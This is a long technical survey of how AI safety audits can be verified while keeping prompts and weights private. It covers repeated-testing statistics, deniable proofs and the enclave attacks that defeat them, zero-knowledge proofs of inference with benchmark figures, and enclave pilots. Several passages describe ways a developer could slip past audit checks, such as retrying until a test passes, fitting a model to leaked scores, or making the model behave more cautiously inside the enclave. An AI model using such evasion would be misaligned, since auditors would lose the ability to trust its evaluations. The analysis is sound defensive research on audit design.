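Even if each test reveals only pass or fail, repeated testing can let a model pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 12, the model's true rate is exactly 2%, and the developer may try again with fresh prompts after each failure. The model has about a 1 in 25 chance of passing each test, so 20 attempts give it a better than even chance of passing at least once.

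Reusing the same prompts is safer with verdicts than with scores. A developer that follows a fixed plan and stops at its first pass can submit at most five different models in five attempts. If each has a true rate of 2%, and so at most a 4% chance of passing by luck, the chance that any of them passes is at most 20%. If the developer sees a score each time, its second model can depend on which of 1,001 possible scores the first received, and its third on which of about a million possible pairs the first two received. Multiplying 4% by numbers this large gives no useful limit, and the auditor can no longer tell a safer model from one fitted to the test.

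### What limits, rounding and noise cost

The simplest protection is to allow only one test per set of prompts. An auditor with 1,000 prompts who expects five rounds of testing would then have 200 for each, and each test would give much weaker evidence. A model with a true rate of 2% gives at most one harmful answer in 200 about 9% of the time, so the auditor would have to allow no harmful answers to match the strictness of the original test. A model with a true rate of 1.2%, well within the claim, would meet that standard only 9% of the time, although it would pass the full test more than half the time.

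Rounding the score to the nearest ten leaves 101 possible values, or just under 7 bits. The reported score in the running case becomes 10, which could mean a count from 5 to 14. A model at exactly 2% would score 14 or lower in about 10% of tests, compared with 4% for 12 or lower, so a cautious reader has to treat the rounded score as weaker evidence. Repeated tests can also reveal the exact count. The auditor can add prompts that it knows draw harmful answers, one at a time. If the third one raises the reported score from 10 to 20, the auditor knows the original count was 12.

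Random noise is harder to strip out. If the machine adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 to each count, the standard deviation of a 2% model's count rises from about 4.4, due to chance alone, to about 6.7. The model would then get a reported score of 12 or lower about 12% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the same noise would hardly matter because the standard deviation from chance alone would be 14, but this would require writing another 9,000 prompts.

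If the machine draws new noise for every query, anyone who repeats the queries enough times can average the noise out. Two hundred queries with a given prompt and 200 without it reduce the error in the difference to 0.5, which is small enough to reveal a single harmful answer in most cases. So the parties have to agree on a total number of queries in advance, and the more they allow, the more noise each answer needs.

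### An auditor with half a key

The other limits concern non-transferability. In a designated-verifier proof, this depends on the auditor knowing its own secret key. In the previous section's small system, which worked modulo 23, that key was 7 and the public value was 13.

Suppose the auditor secretly brings in an outsider before the audit. The auditor picks 3, the outsider picks 4, and they multiply their public values, 8 and 16, to get 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The developer sees 13, which looks like any other public value, but nobody knows the secret number behind it, 3 + 4 = 7. The auditor therefore can't forge a proof without the outsider's help. The outsider knows it gave none, so a proof made for the auditor convinces the outsider too.

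Requiring the auditor to prove knowledge of its key when it registers doesn't help, because the two can give that proof together:

1. The auditor picks the random number 1 and the outsider picks 5. They send the product of $2^1$ and $2^5$, which is 18.
2. The registrar replies with the challenge 5.
3. The auditor computes $1 + 5 \cdot 3 = 16$, or 5 modulo 11, and the outsider computes $5 + 5 \cdot 4 = 25$, or 3. They send the sum, 8.
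4. The registrar checks that $2^8$ equals $18 \cdot 13^5$. Both are 3, so it accepts.

Jakobsson and colleagues' scheme for several verifiers used the same arithmetic, but there the developer knew whom it was convincing.

*Secure Function Evaluation vs. Deniability in OTR and similar protocols* (greg, 2012), published in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, describes a full attack of this kind on OTR, a chat protocol designed for deniability. It starts from how OTR authenticates messages. Each message carries a tag computed with a key that both parties share, and anyone who can check a tag can also create one, so the recipient could have invented the whole conversation.

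In the attack, the recipient and an observer each contribute a secret number to the key exchange, so that neither can compute the tag key alone. They check each tag by secure function evaluation, a joint computation that gives them an agreed output without revealing either one's input to the other. The observer sees an encrypted message and learns that its tag is valid. Later the recipient can decrypt the messages it chooses for the observer, who knows that the recipient couldn't have made the tags. The sender notices nothing, and the recipient and observer don't have to trust each other.

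This convinces only an observer who took part from the start. A competitor or a plaintiff's expert who buys the auditor's file afterwards learns nothing from it, because the observer and the auditor could have made it up together.

### A key locked in hardware

A chip can take the observer's place, and it can also convince people who weren't there. In the simplest live proof, a stranger couldn't tell whether the auditor had received the 18 before choosing the challenge 5. If a secure enclave in the auditor's machine picks the challenge and signs a statement that it received the 18 first, a stranger who trusts the chip's manufacturer has evidence of that order.

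Mateus and Vaudenay formalize this with a model in which a malicious verifier may use a "trusted agent", which is secure hardware that it can program. They show that protocols that do not use tamper-proof devices themselves are not deniable against such a verifier. In a talk, Vaudenay (2009) distinguished evidence passed on afterwards from evidence that convinces someone during the exchange. A trusted agent can authenticate the first kind, and an attacker can obtain the second by registering a rogue key. A proof that the auditor does *not* know its own key is enough to make the second attack possible again, and secure hardware can supply such a proof.

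According to Mateus and Vaudenay, strict key registration can restore deniability, but only with key escrow, where someone else holds a copy of the key. The auditor can then no longer use the chip to show that nobody could have forged the proof. The drawback for an audit is that anyone with the auditor's key can also fool the auditor, so the auditor would have to trust the escrow holder never to give the key to the developer.

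In *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019) carried out such an attack on the messaging app Signal. Signal's key exchange combines long-term identity keys with short-lived ones. Anybody can fake an exchange between any two people by inventing both short-lived keys, so a transcript proves nothing by itself.

A prototype ran the recipient's cryptography inside an enclave built with Intel SGX, a secure-hardware feature of Intel processors. The enclave generated the recipient's short-lived key and never released it. It also kept a transcript of the session and produced a signed attestation covering all of it. Anyone who trusts Intel's hardware can conclude that the recipient didn't have the key needed to forge the messages, so the messages must have come from the sender. The recipient's long-term key can stay outside the enclave,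 so an attacker who breaks into a phone can immediately start collecting messages that can be proved to come from their senders. One student with no SGX experience built the prototype in under three months.

Gunn and colleagues also prove that, for protocols that authenticate the sender and don't themselves use secure hardware, a recipient with such hardware can make an attested transcript that convinces a sceptical outsider, even years later, without the sender being able to detect it. Gunn and colleagues extend this result to zero-knowledge proofs, where a verifier with secure hardware can prove to others anything it can check for itself.

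An auditor may be able to produce transferable evidence even if the developer uses no special protocol. Gunn and colleagues describe how an enclave can log in to a web messaging service over an ordinary encrypted connection and attest to what the server sent back. An auditor's connection to a developer's API generally works the same way. An unsigned transcript of 12 harmful answers, which looked deniable in the first section, could therefore become transferable evidence.

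One practical obstacle was that production SGX enclaves needed a signing key approved by Intel, though Gunn and colleagues didn't expect this to stop a well-resourced attacker. With more effort, anyone could instead use a TPM, another kind of security chip. The outsider also has to trust the chip, but the attacker needs to convince only the people who matter to the victim, and a few journalists may be enough.

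Signal's developers replied that they did not consider this "an issue that affects deniability in practice". Their documentation already warned that someone who works with a third party during a conversation can prove to that party what was said. Gunn and colleagues accept that the attack does not break any formal guarantee. They argue that users expect more than the formal definition offers, and that many processors now include widely trusted hardware that can provide such proof. For audits, their argument seems stronger than Signal's. Few chat partners would go to the trouble of running an enclave, but an auditing firm has technical staff, controls its own servers and may have good reasons to want proof.

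### Defences against attestation

Gunn and colleagues propose several defences, all of which ask something of the recipient. Put in terms of an audit, with the developer as the sender:

- The auditor runs the whole protocol in an enclave and proves to the developer that this software never attests to messages. The developer must then trust a large program, and showing that it contains no covert way to attest is very difficult.
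- The auditor's enclave proves that the key lies *outside* protected memory, where the auditor could use it to forge. The trusted code shrinks to a memory check and one cryptographic operation, small enough for formal verification to be realistic. In exchange, the auditor gives up hardware protection for that key.
- The two sides identify each other in person and use keys made for that one relationship. The device can prove only that all the messages came from the same unknown party, because it didn't witness the meeting.
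- They use a protocol in which the auditor's long-term key is enough to forge messages to its own enclave. This fails if the auditor generated that key inside the enclave in the first place.

Aalto University, where Gunn and colleagues did the work, says hardware-based defences can stop the attack completely, but the paper limits this to attackers who can change a device's software and not its hardware. Someone with physical access can run one trusted system inside another and use the outer one to attest to what the inner one was meant to keep secret. Gunn and colleagues prove that no defence works against such an attacker as long as the protocol authenticates the sender. An auditor has physical access to its own machines, and it can hardly give up authentication because it has to know whose model it is testing. In-person identification is probably the most practical option for a one-off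 audit, because the two organisations will meet anyway. It would not remove evidence in the model's answers, such as a style or inside information that only one company's model could have produced.

### Proving complete knowledge

Alternatively, the auditor could prove that it holds its key without restrictions. An ordinary proof of knowledge doesn't show this, as the joint registration above demonstrates. Cryptocurrency systems have the same weakness. They assume that each private key belongs to one person or organisation, and the wallet platform presented in *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) shows how fragile that assumption is.

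Dziembowski and colleagues published individual cryptography in 2023, and Kelkar and colleagues introduced a related idea, proofs of complete knowledge, in 2024. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains that both require the prover to compute a hash function on a huge number of inputs. The designers assume that an enclave or a joint computation can handle only a fraction of these inputs, so the prover must see the rest in the clear, and those are enough to reveal the secret.

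In a proof based on Schnorr's protocol, the auditor would answer many challenges to the same first message and hash each answer, looking for a rare output. As in the previous section, anyone who sees two of those answers can work out the key. A party that keeps its key in an enclave therefore has to either do nearly all the hashing there, which is too slow, or send the answers to a faster machine outside, which exposes the key.

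The prover has to do so much hashing that it burdens honest provers too, and the earlier papers suggest using old Bitcoin-mining hardware. D'Antona and colleagues make the prover compute the hashes one after another, each depending on the last. This greatly hinders joint computation, because the parties must exchange messages at every step, and the scheme therefore needs far fewer hashes. They hope this will let honest parties use standard hardware, and they add a variant that needs a lot of memory throughout, to protect better against enclaves.

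In an audit, the auditor would give such a proof once, when it registers its key. The developer could then be fairly confident that the auditor could have forged any designated-verifier proof made for that key. The guarantee depends on how much hashing secure hardware can do, which changes over time. The guarantee also covers only the key. If the proof arrives over a connection that identifies the developer's server, an enclave at the auditor's end can still attest to the connection, and a live proof that doesn't use an auditor's key gets no added protection. Registering this way also makes the key less secure, since an honest auditor might prefer to keep it in hardware to protect it from thieves.

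### The auditor who forges

If all these protections work, the auditor's file proves nothing to anyone else, because the auditor can fake it. An auditor secretly working for a competitor could write 40 harmful answers, attach a valid designated-verifier proof and claim that the model had failed. A bribed auditor could produce an equally valid record with only 3. The developer can also dismiss a true record of failure as fake, and nothing in the file can show otherwise.

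An outsider can then give the record only as much weight as the auditor's word. Suppose outsiders think that 10% of models like this one break the 2% limit, that an honest audit would catch every one that does, and that the auditor would invent a failure for 5% of the models that don't. A leaked record of failure raises their estimate of the chance that this model breaks the limit from 10% to 69%. If they think the auditor would invent a failure for only 0.1% of those models, the estimate rises to 99%. So deniability protects the developer best when outsiders distrust the auditor, but then the auditor's favourable reports are of little use to the developer.

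OTR has a feature that could reduce this tension. As greg explains, the two parties publish their old tag keys once they have moved on to new ones, so that anyone could have forged the earlier messages. An auditor could likewise publish its key after the audit. A thief who stole the file after that could have forged it without the auditor's help, so outsiders who trust the auditor would no longer have grounds to believe the thief. This fails if somebody can show that the file existed before the key was published, for example because they recorded the traffic at the time. The auditor would also need a new key for each audit.

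Secure hardware can solve this problem by removing the deniability. Gunn and colleagues suggest openly using an enclave to turn forgeable tags into signatures that anyone can check, so that accident investigators could rely on a report from a car's airbag sensor. The same arrangement would stop an auditor from inventing results, but it would also leave the developer with a permanent, provable record of its model's 12 failures.

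### Claims and copies

Deniability limits what a file proves, but a thief can still run stolen weights or train on leaked prompts without proving where they came from. Decoys make such misuse somewhat harder. If an auditor hides its 1,000 real prompts among 9,000 plausible fakes, a dishonest developer can still train its model to refuse all 10,000, including the real ones.

Someone offered a copy of a model's weights can also test whether it is genuine by running it and comparing its answers with those of the developer's public service. If the answers match on enough unusual questions, the buyer has good evidence that the copy is genuine, even if the audit protocol keeps its transcripts deniable.

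A poorly chosen commitment makes this easier. If the developer publishes a plain hash of its weights before the audit to prove that it doesn't swap models later, anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can hash it and confirm that it is genuine. The same goes for a plain hash of the auditor's prompts. Commitments like the one in the previous section mix in a secret random number, so the weights or prompts alone are not enough to check for a match. A thief who steals that number along with the file can still check, so the parties should store it separately.

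## Measured prototypes: cryptographic proofs about models

Committing to a model's weights takes very little computation, but proving what those weights do with 1,000 prompts takes a lot, and researchers have been trying to reduce that amount since about 2017. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review 27 of the resulting studies in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, and divide the field into proofs about training, testing and single answers. The audit in the running example needs a proof about testing, which shows that the committed model earned the reported score on the agreed prompts.

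### One proof from start to finish

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole sequence. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, which fixes the model. A later design, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), specifies the order more strictly. The auditor chooses the scoring rule, then the developer commits to the weights, and only after that the auditor reveals the test.

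Next, the developer translates the model's arithmetic into constraints, which are equations between whole numbers that hold only if every step is correct. Neural networks normally compute with fractions, so the developer multiplies everything by a scale factor and rounds. Suppose a neuron with weights 0.50 and 0.25 receives the inputs 0.83 and 0.41, giving an output of 0.5175. With a scale factor of 100, the sum becomes $50 \cdot 83 + 25 \cdot 41 = 5{,}175$. Both the weights and the inputs were multiplied by 100, so the developer divides the sum by 100 once and rounds to get 52, which represents 0.52.

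Constraints can express addition and multiplication directly, but not division. ZKAudit, the system presented in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, handles a rounded division with

$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c,$$

where $a$ is the number to divide, $c$ the divisor, $b$ the claimed result and $r$ a remainder. In the example, $2 \cdot 5{,}175 + 100 = 10{,}450$, which equals $200 \cdot 52 + 50$. A developer that claimed 51 would need a remainder of 250, and one that claimed 53 would need −150. Both are out of range, so only 52 passes. For functions such as exponentials, the developer shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

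Translating a model into whole numbers can change how it behaves. Earlier systems always rounded down, and when ZKAudit's designers rounded to the nearest number instead, one image classifier's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 70.4%. In another of their examples, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities should produce 1/3 and 2/3, but a careless conversion produces 25% and 50%. A valid proof about the converted model would then describe a model that behaves differently from the original. The risk is greater for a language model, because one changed word can alter everything that follows. An auditor should therefore compare the whole-number copy with the real product before relying on the proof.

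In South and colleagues' system, the developer can run the whole test at normal speed and generate the proofs later, in parallel if it has enough machines. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the system needs a proof for each token.

The developer can prove the score by releasing the answers together with their proofs. Anyone can then count the failures, but they can also look for patterns the developer never agreed to disclose, or train an imitation on the answers. Or the developer can make a further proof that checks all the others, and release only the score, "12 of 1,000". That hides the 12 harmful texts, but the grading now has to happen inside the proof. South and colleagues expect such grading to be much harder when the answers are long. For a test of programming ability, the developer would have to prove that the tokens came in the right order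 and that the resulting code ran correctly. If the grader is a language model, the developer must prove its work too.

The last step links the committed model to the one customers use. Anyone who receives a suspicious answer can challenge the developer to prove that the committed weights produce it. If 1% of answers came from a different model, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. To be able to reproduce an answer, the developer has to record any random choices the model made. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) suggest secure hardware or signed logs for the same purpose.

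### Small models, 2024 and 2025

South and colleagues built their system on ezkl, a toolkit that converts models from a common file format into constraints. They tested it on models ranging from a regression with about 30 parameters to an image decoder with 1.07 million. The decoder took 142 seconds to prove. A miniature language model, nanoGPT, took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) although it had only 250,000 parameters, because proving time depends on the number of operations and not directly on the number of parameters. Checking the nanoGPT proof took 2.69 seconds.

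Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. To prove one step of nanoGPT, the developer needed a 219 GB file called a proving key, although the finished proof was only 0.7 MB. NanoGPT is far too weak to be worth auditing, yet one machine would need about 17 years to prove all 1,000 answers in the running example if each had 200 tokens.

ZKAudit extended such proofs to training by proving single steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds. For a small film recommender, proving each step took 3 to 24 seconds.

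The paper also estimates what complete audits would cost at cloud-computing prices. An auditor checking whether the recommender was ranking an item suspiciously low could estimate the item's position to within 5 percentage points from 600 samples, for $0.42. Estimating it to within 1 point would require 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Checking 1,020 training images of flowers against a copyright holder's work would cost $108, and an audit that required training the recommender twice would cost $8,456. The paper compares the last figure with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison favors the method, since a small film recommender is much simpler than a large company's accounts.

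Scaramuzza and colleagues later built software around ezkl and a second toolkit to manage the whole audit. They proved one answer from MobileNet v2 in about 7.8 seconds on a desktop computer. A version with 415,000 parameters took just as long, which they attribute to ezkl padding every model in the series to the same size. They ran each size only once. The 7.8 seconds is also hard to reconcile with nanoGPT's 46 minutes, because the smallest MobileNet does about as many calculations as nanoGPT and the largest does roughly 30 times as many. Better software and different hardware may explain some of the difference, but it would be unwise to plan an audit around the faster figure without repeating the measurement.

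### Language models

By 2024, two other systems, ZKML and zkLLM, had produced proofs for recognisable language models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that ZKML proved an answer from GPT-2 in about an hour, and gives the model's size as 81 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) credits ZKML with the first complete proof of this kind for GPT-2, and ZKML's successor, zkLLM, with moving the work to graphics processors and scaling to a model with 13 billion parameters.

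At that size, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it, according to *DiFR* (2025). Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues reran zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using a single consumer graphics card, for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Proving took 388 seconds and verification took 2.36 seconds. A more general compiler from 2025 took 2,646 seconds per token for a model of the same size.

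*DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. That seems too pessimistic for an audit. The developer has to commit to the weights only once, and a single pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the model's prediction at every position, so a separate pass for each token should be unnecessary. Liang and colleagues score whole sequences this way.

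Their figures are among the best so far. With 512-token sequences, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and verification took less than half a second. These are benchmarks of the model's main operations, so a complete proof could take longer. If each prompt and answer fitted into one sequence, proving 1,000 of them would take about 36 hours at 13 billion parameters, compared with a little over nine days at zkLLM's speed. Neither total includes grading. A developer could tolerate either time for a one-off audit, but not for every answer it sends to customers.

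If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one of the largest models, with 405 billion parameters, would need a little over an hour per sequence, or about 47 days of machine time for the whole test. A developer could divide this work among many machines. *NanoZK* (2026) makes that easier by giving each layer of the model its own proof of a few kilobytes, so that different machines can work on different layers. But the 47 days are an extrapolation, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that existing systems can handle at most about 13 billion parameters.

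### Checking a sample

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the work by checking only a small part of the calculation. The developer commits to all the values the model computes while producing its answer. The auditor then picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks for its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The auditor checks the sum, moves to a random neuron among those inputs, and repeats the process back to the prompt. Two different models differ mainly in their late layers, so most checks would miss the difference if the neurons were scattered at random, as in an earlier idea.

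On the 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took the developer 5.8 milliseconds and verification took the auditor 12.4 milliseconds. The evidence was 3.4 MB. The method reliably distinguished the model's base and chat versions. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge internal values that would support a false answer, but none came close to succeeding in about 3.5 million path checks.

That is evidence that the forgeries they tried fail, but they have no proof that every forgery would. If a developer tampers with a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, checking one random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting it. The method also isn't zero-knowledge. About half of the 3.4 MB is model weights and the data that authenticates them, so checking one path for each of 1,000 prompts would give the auditor more than a gigabyte of this material. Anyone could check those weights against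 the developer's public commitment. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the sampled path in zero knowledge, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole calculation.

An auditor can also sample whole answers at random and demand a full proof for each. Suppose the developer commits to all 1,000 answers but has secretly replaced 20 harmful ones with harmless text. Checking 100 answers gives the auditor an 88% chance of catching at least one replacement, and checking 300 raises the chance above 99.9%. The weights stay hidden, and the proving work is 90% less with 100 proofs, or 70% less with 300, than proving every answer.

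Scaramuzza and colleagues measured this approach on small models. Proving one answer in ten cut the average time per answer for a logistic regression from about 600 milliseconds to 59, and proving one in 1,000 cut it to 1.5. But their test stream had only 300 inputs. At the lowest sampling rate, the other model appeared to run faster than it did without proofs, probably because the random draw selected no inputs.

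| System | Largest model | Time to prove | Time to verify | What stays hidden | Whom it convinces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Image decoder, 1.07 million parameters; language model, 250,000 | 142 s; 2,781 s per token | 0.42 s; 2.69 s | Weights | Anyone |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million | 47.5–328 s per training step on one image | 0.01 s | Weights and training data | Anyone |
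| Scaramuzza and colleagues | Image classifier, 3.5 million | 7.8 s | 0.15–0.33 s, on smaller models | Weights and, if needed, inputs | Anyone |
| zkLLM | Language model, 13 billion | 803 s per pass, after 986 s to commit | 2.36 s, at 7 billion | Weights | The verifier in a live exchange |
| Liang and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion | 131 s, main operations only | Under 0.5 s | Weights, internal values and training data | Anyone |
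| Anchuri and colleagues | Language model, 7 billion | About 0.006 s | 0.012 s | Only the values the auditor doesn't sample | The auditor who picks the sample |

All but the last of these systems protect the developer's weights, and none hides the prompts from the developer. South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, of which the public would see only a hash, but the party making the proof would still need the questions.

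### Why most proofs convince everyone

Most of these designers wanted to make trust in an auditor unnecessary. South and colleagues write for customers who would otherwise have to take a developer's word for its test results. ZKAudit's designers argue that a developer and its critics can rarely find a third party that both trust, so they let anyone check the proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues assume an auditor who isn't present when the developer makes the proof and may want to recheck it months later. The available tools also encourage designers to make proofs that anyone can check. Both ezkl and ZKAudit rely on halo2, a proof system from the cryptocurrency Zcash, where strangers have to be able to check each other's transactions.

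zkLLM is a partial exception, since *DiFR* describes it as an interactive protocol. Replacing the verifier's random challenges with a hash would make its proofs public too. The same replacement is riskier for the sampling method. A hash would let a dishonest developer try again in private until it drew a path that missed the tampering, and Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure one-message version as an open problem.

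A developer that wants deniability could keep one of these short formats and add the either-or clause about the auditor's key to the statement being proved. The clause would add little to a proof that already contains millions of constraints.

The original VOLE-based proofs also convince only the auditor, but they require much more communication. If the developer sent one eight-byte number per multiplication, it would send about 56 GB for a single token processed by a 7-billion-parameter model. zkLLM's proof for a model of that size is 183 kB. Checking whole matrix products at once can greatly reduce the 56 GB, but each new auditor would still need its own session with the developer.

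Mystique (2021) is the best-known application of VOLE to machine learning. Liang and colleagues group it with proofs for image classifiers and general neural networks, and name zkLLM and the newer zkGPT as the systems aimed at language models. It is unclear whether anyone has run a complete VOLE-based proof on a language model with billions of parameters, so there is no firm basis for comparing its speed with that of the systems in the table.

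If the developer switched to a proof that convinces only the auditor, a regulator, court or customer would again have to take the auditor's word, and nobody could settle a later dispute by rechecking the proof. It may suit both sides better if the developer publishes a proof of the total, 12 out of 1,000, and uses a designated-verifier proof to show the auditor which texts were harmful.

### Proving a training run

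Proofs about training are further from practical use. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. *VeriLoRA* takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model, in which a developer adjusts only a small set of added weights. Training a leading model from scratch involves millions of steps that change all the weights, and an earlier estimate found that proving such a run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself.

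Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to cut this with commitments and sampling:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a description of the procedure.
2. During training, its processors continually hash selected intermediate values. A separate device on the network cables hashes the traffic between machines, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
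3. The auditor picks a step and some of the values in it. The developer repeats that step and proves that the chosen values are correct.

A sample of 4,605 values would almost certainly reveal tampering that affected at least 1% of all the values. If the developer had altered only one value in 10,000, a sample of that size would reveal it about 37% of the time.

Only some of the supporting figures are measurements. The repeat in the third step has to reproduce the original calculation bit for bit. This requirement slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors. The total overhead of 2% to 10% for a 405-billion-parameter model is a projection, as is the estimate that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months. The paper lists 13 open problems. It describes the riskiest as a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation that determines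 how to change each weight) for a model with at least a million parameters, and states that nobody has demonstrated one. ZKAudit's steps on MobileNet v2 seem to contradict this, unless the claim covers only the fractional arithmetic that processors perform, which ZKAudit replaces with whole numbers.

The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run, a stage in which developers commonly teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Even a complete system would therefore miss much of what determines the 2% rate. It could help more with claims about how much computation a developer used or what data the developer trained on.

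### What a valid proof leaves open

Benchmarks can measure how much time, memory and communication a proof needs, and test whether a correct calculation passes the check. Whether every false claim fails depends on the security proof and on whether the software implements it faithfully, so benchmarks can't establish this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* found that the guarantees of such certificates can fail in practice when their assumptions do not hold.

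Even a flawless proof is, as South and colleagues write, "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Liang and colleagues suggest a safety check that scores the probability the model assigns to a given refusal. This is convenient to prove because it produces one number from one pass, but a model can assign a fairly high probability to a refusal and still sometimes write the harmful answer. The average can also be high even if the model nearly always complies with 12 of the prompts. Counting harmful answers avoids that problem, but the count still depends on which requests the auditor thought to include. If all 1,000 prompts are in English and the model answers the same requests freely in another language, the developer can still correctly prove that the model's rate of harmful answers on the test was 1.2%.

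## Pilots with secure enclaves

An enclave can hide the prompts from the developer, unlike the proof systems in the previous section. It also doesn't require a proof of each calculation, but both sides have to trust the chip, its manufacturer and all the software on the machine.

### Before either side sends a secret

Trask and colleagues describe the sequence for modern enclaves, which protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). For the test with 1,000 prompts it would go like this:

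1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new encryption key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key stays inside dedicated hardware, which destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who copies the memory should get only scrambled data.
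3. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the test. Together these hashes form the measurement.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, a random number chosen by whoever asked for the report, and a public key that the enclave has just generated.
5. The developer and the auditor each ask for a report. Each checks the signature, the random number and the measurement, which has to match the software they agreed on.
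6. Only then do they encrypt the weights and the prompts with the help of the enclave's new public key, so that nothing outside that enclave can decrypt them.

The random number stops a dishonest host from presenting an old report, and the public key stops it from showing a valid report from one machine while collecting the prompts on another.

The machine usually computes the measurement as a chain. If $m$ is the value so far and $L$ is the next layer, the machine replaces $m$ with $H(m, L)$, where $H$ is a hash function. Changing one character of the operating system changes the final value, and nobody can find a later layer that restores the original value.

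A matching hash shows only that the machine loaded some fixed piece of software. To identify that software, someone has to build it from its public source code and get the same hash, which works only if every build comes out identical. Trask and colleagues want every layer above the processor's own closed code to be checkable this way. One honest person can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. Everyone has to trust Intel or AMD for the closed code, but all customers get the same version, so a host can't alter it to target one auditor.

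A large language model also needs a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory and signing key. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues explain in *ENCLAVEX* (2026) that the verifier checks a second signed report against reference values from NVIDIA, and that the two processors encrypt everything they send each other. Checking both processors took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 trials, but the test machine was a pre-production model and the team had to skip some of the checks.

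The measurement describes the software at the moment it loads. Trask and colleagues point out that if remote login is still switched on, an administrator can sign in afterwards and change the program. Schambach and colleagues found the same weakness in Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters of machines, where administrators can open a session inside a protected virtual machine and read its contents. The agreed software therefore has to leave out remote login and similar kinds of access. Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or test software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That seems too optimistic unless something keeps measuring while the model runs, because the measurement is taken at start-up.

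### Code that neither side wants to show

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the company that owns the machine. An audit has two customers on the same machine, and they don't trust each other either. This is easy to fix if both can read all the code. For example, two millionaires who want to know who is richer can agree on a short open program that takes both bank balances, outputs the richer person's name and deletes everything. Each checks the enclave's measurement to confirm that it is running that program, then sends a balance.

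In an audit, the developer's inference code and the auditor's grading code may both be secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list. The listed functions do basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and can't send anything over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks the blacked-out parts against the list when a party submits its code. The auditor can then approve inference code it can't read, because that code can't leak the prompts.

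The list limits where data can go, but it reveals little about what the hidden code computes. A developer could still use basic arithmetic alone to build a filter that makes the model more cautious inside the enclave than in the product.

### Three benchmarks without a GPU

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The prototype ran on ordinary processors, without a GPU and with limited memory, so they had to shrink the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They quantized it, storing each weight less precisely, with about 4 bits instead of 16.

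They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the quantized model on two machines without an enclave, one with the same number of processor cores and one at the same hourly price. They also ran the full-precision model on a GPU.

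| | Enclave | No enclave, same cores | No enclave, same price | GPU, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The three columns without a GPU all use the same quantized model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between them to randomness in generating the answers. The quantized model scored between 6 and 10 percentage points lower on MMLU than the model on the GPU, and about 0.1 lower on XSum. Some of that gap may come from a different limit on input length. In a separate test outside the enclave, doubling the precision to 8 bits raised MMLU accuracy only from 56.2% to 57.5%, counting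 only answers in the required format.

Chance affected the safety result more than quantization did. The same quantized model had toxicity rates from 1.7% to 2.4% (12 toxic answers out of 500). A developer that had promised at most 2% would have passed or failed depending on the run.

The audited model is still only a quantized copy of the product. The enclave can do the quantizing itself and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one. This proves where the copy came from, but not that the two behave alike. The whole-number copies used in cryptographic proofs have the same weakness.

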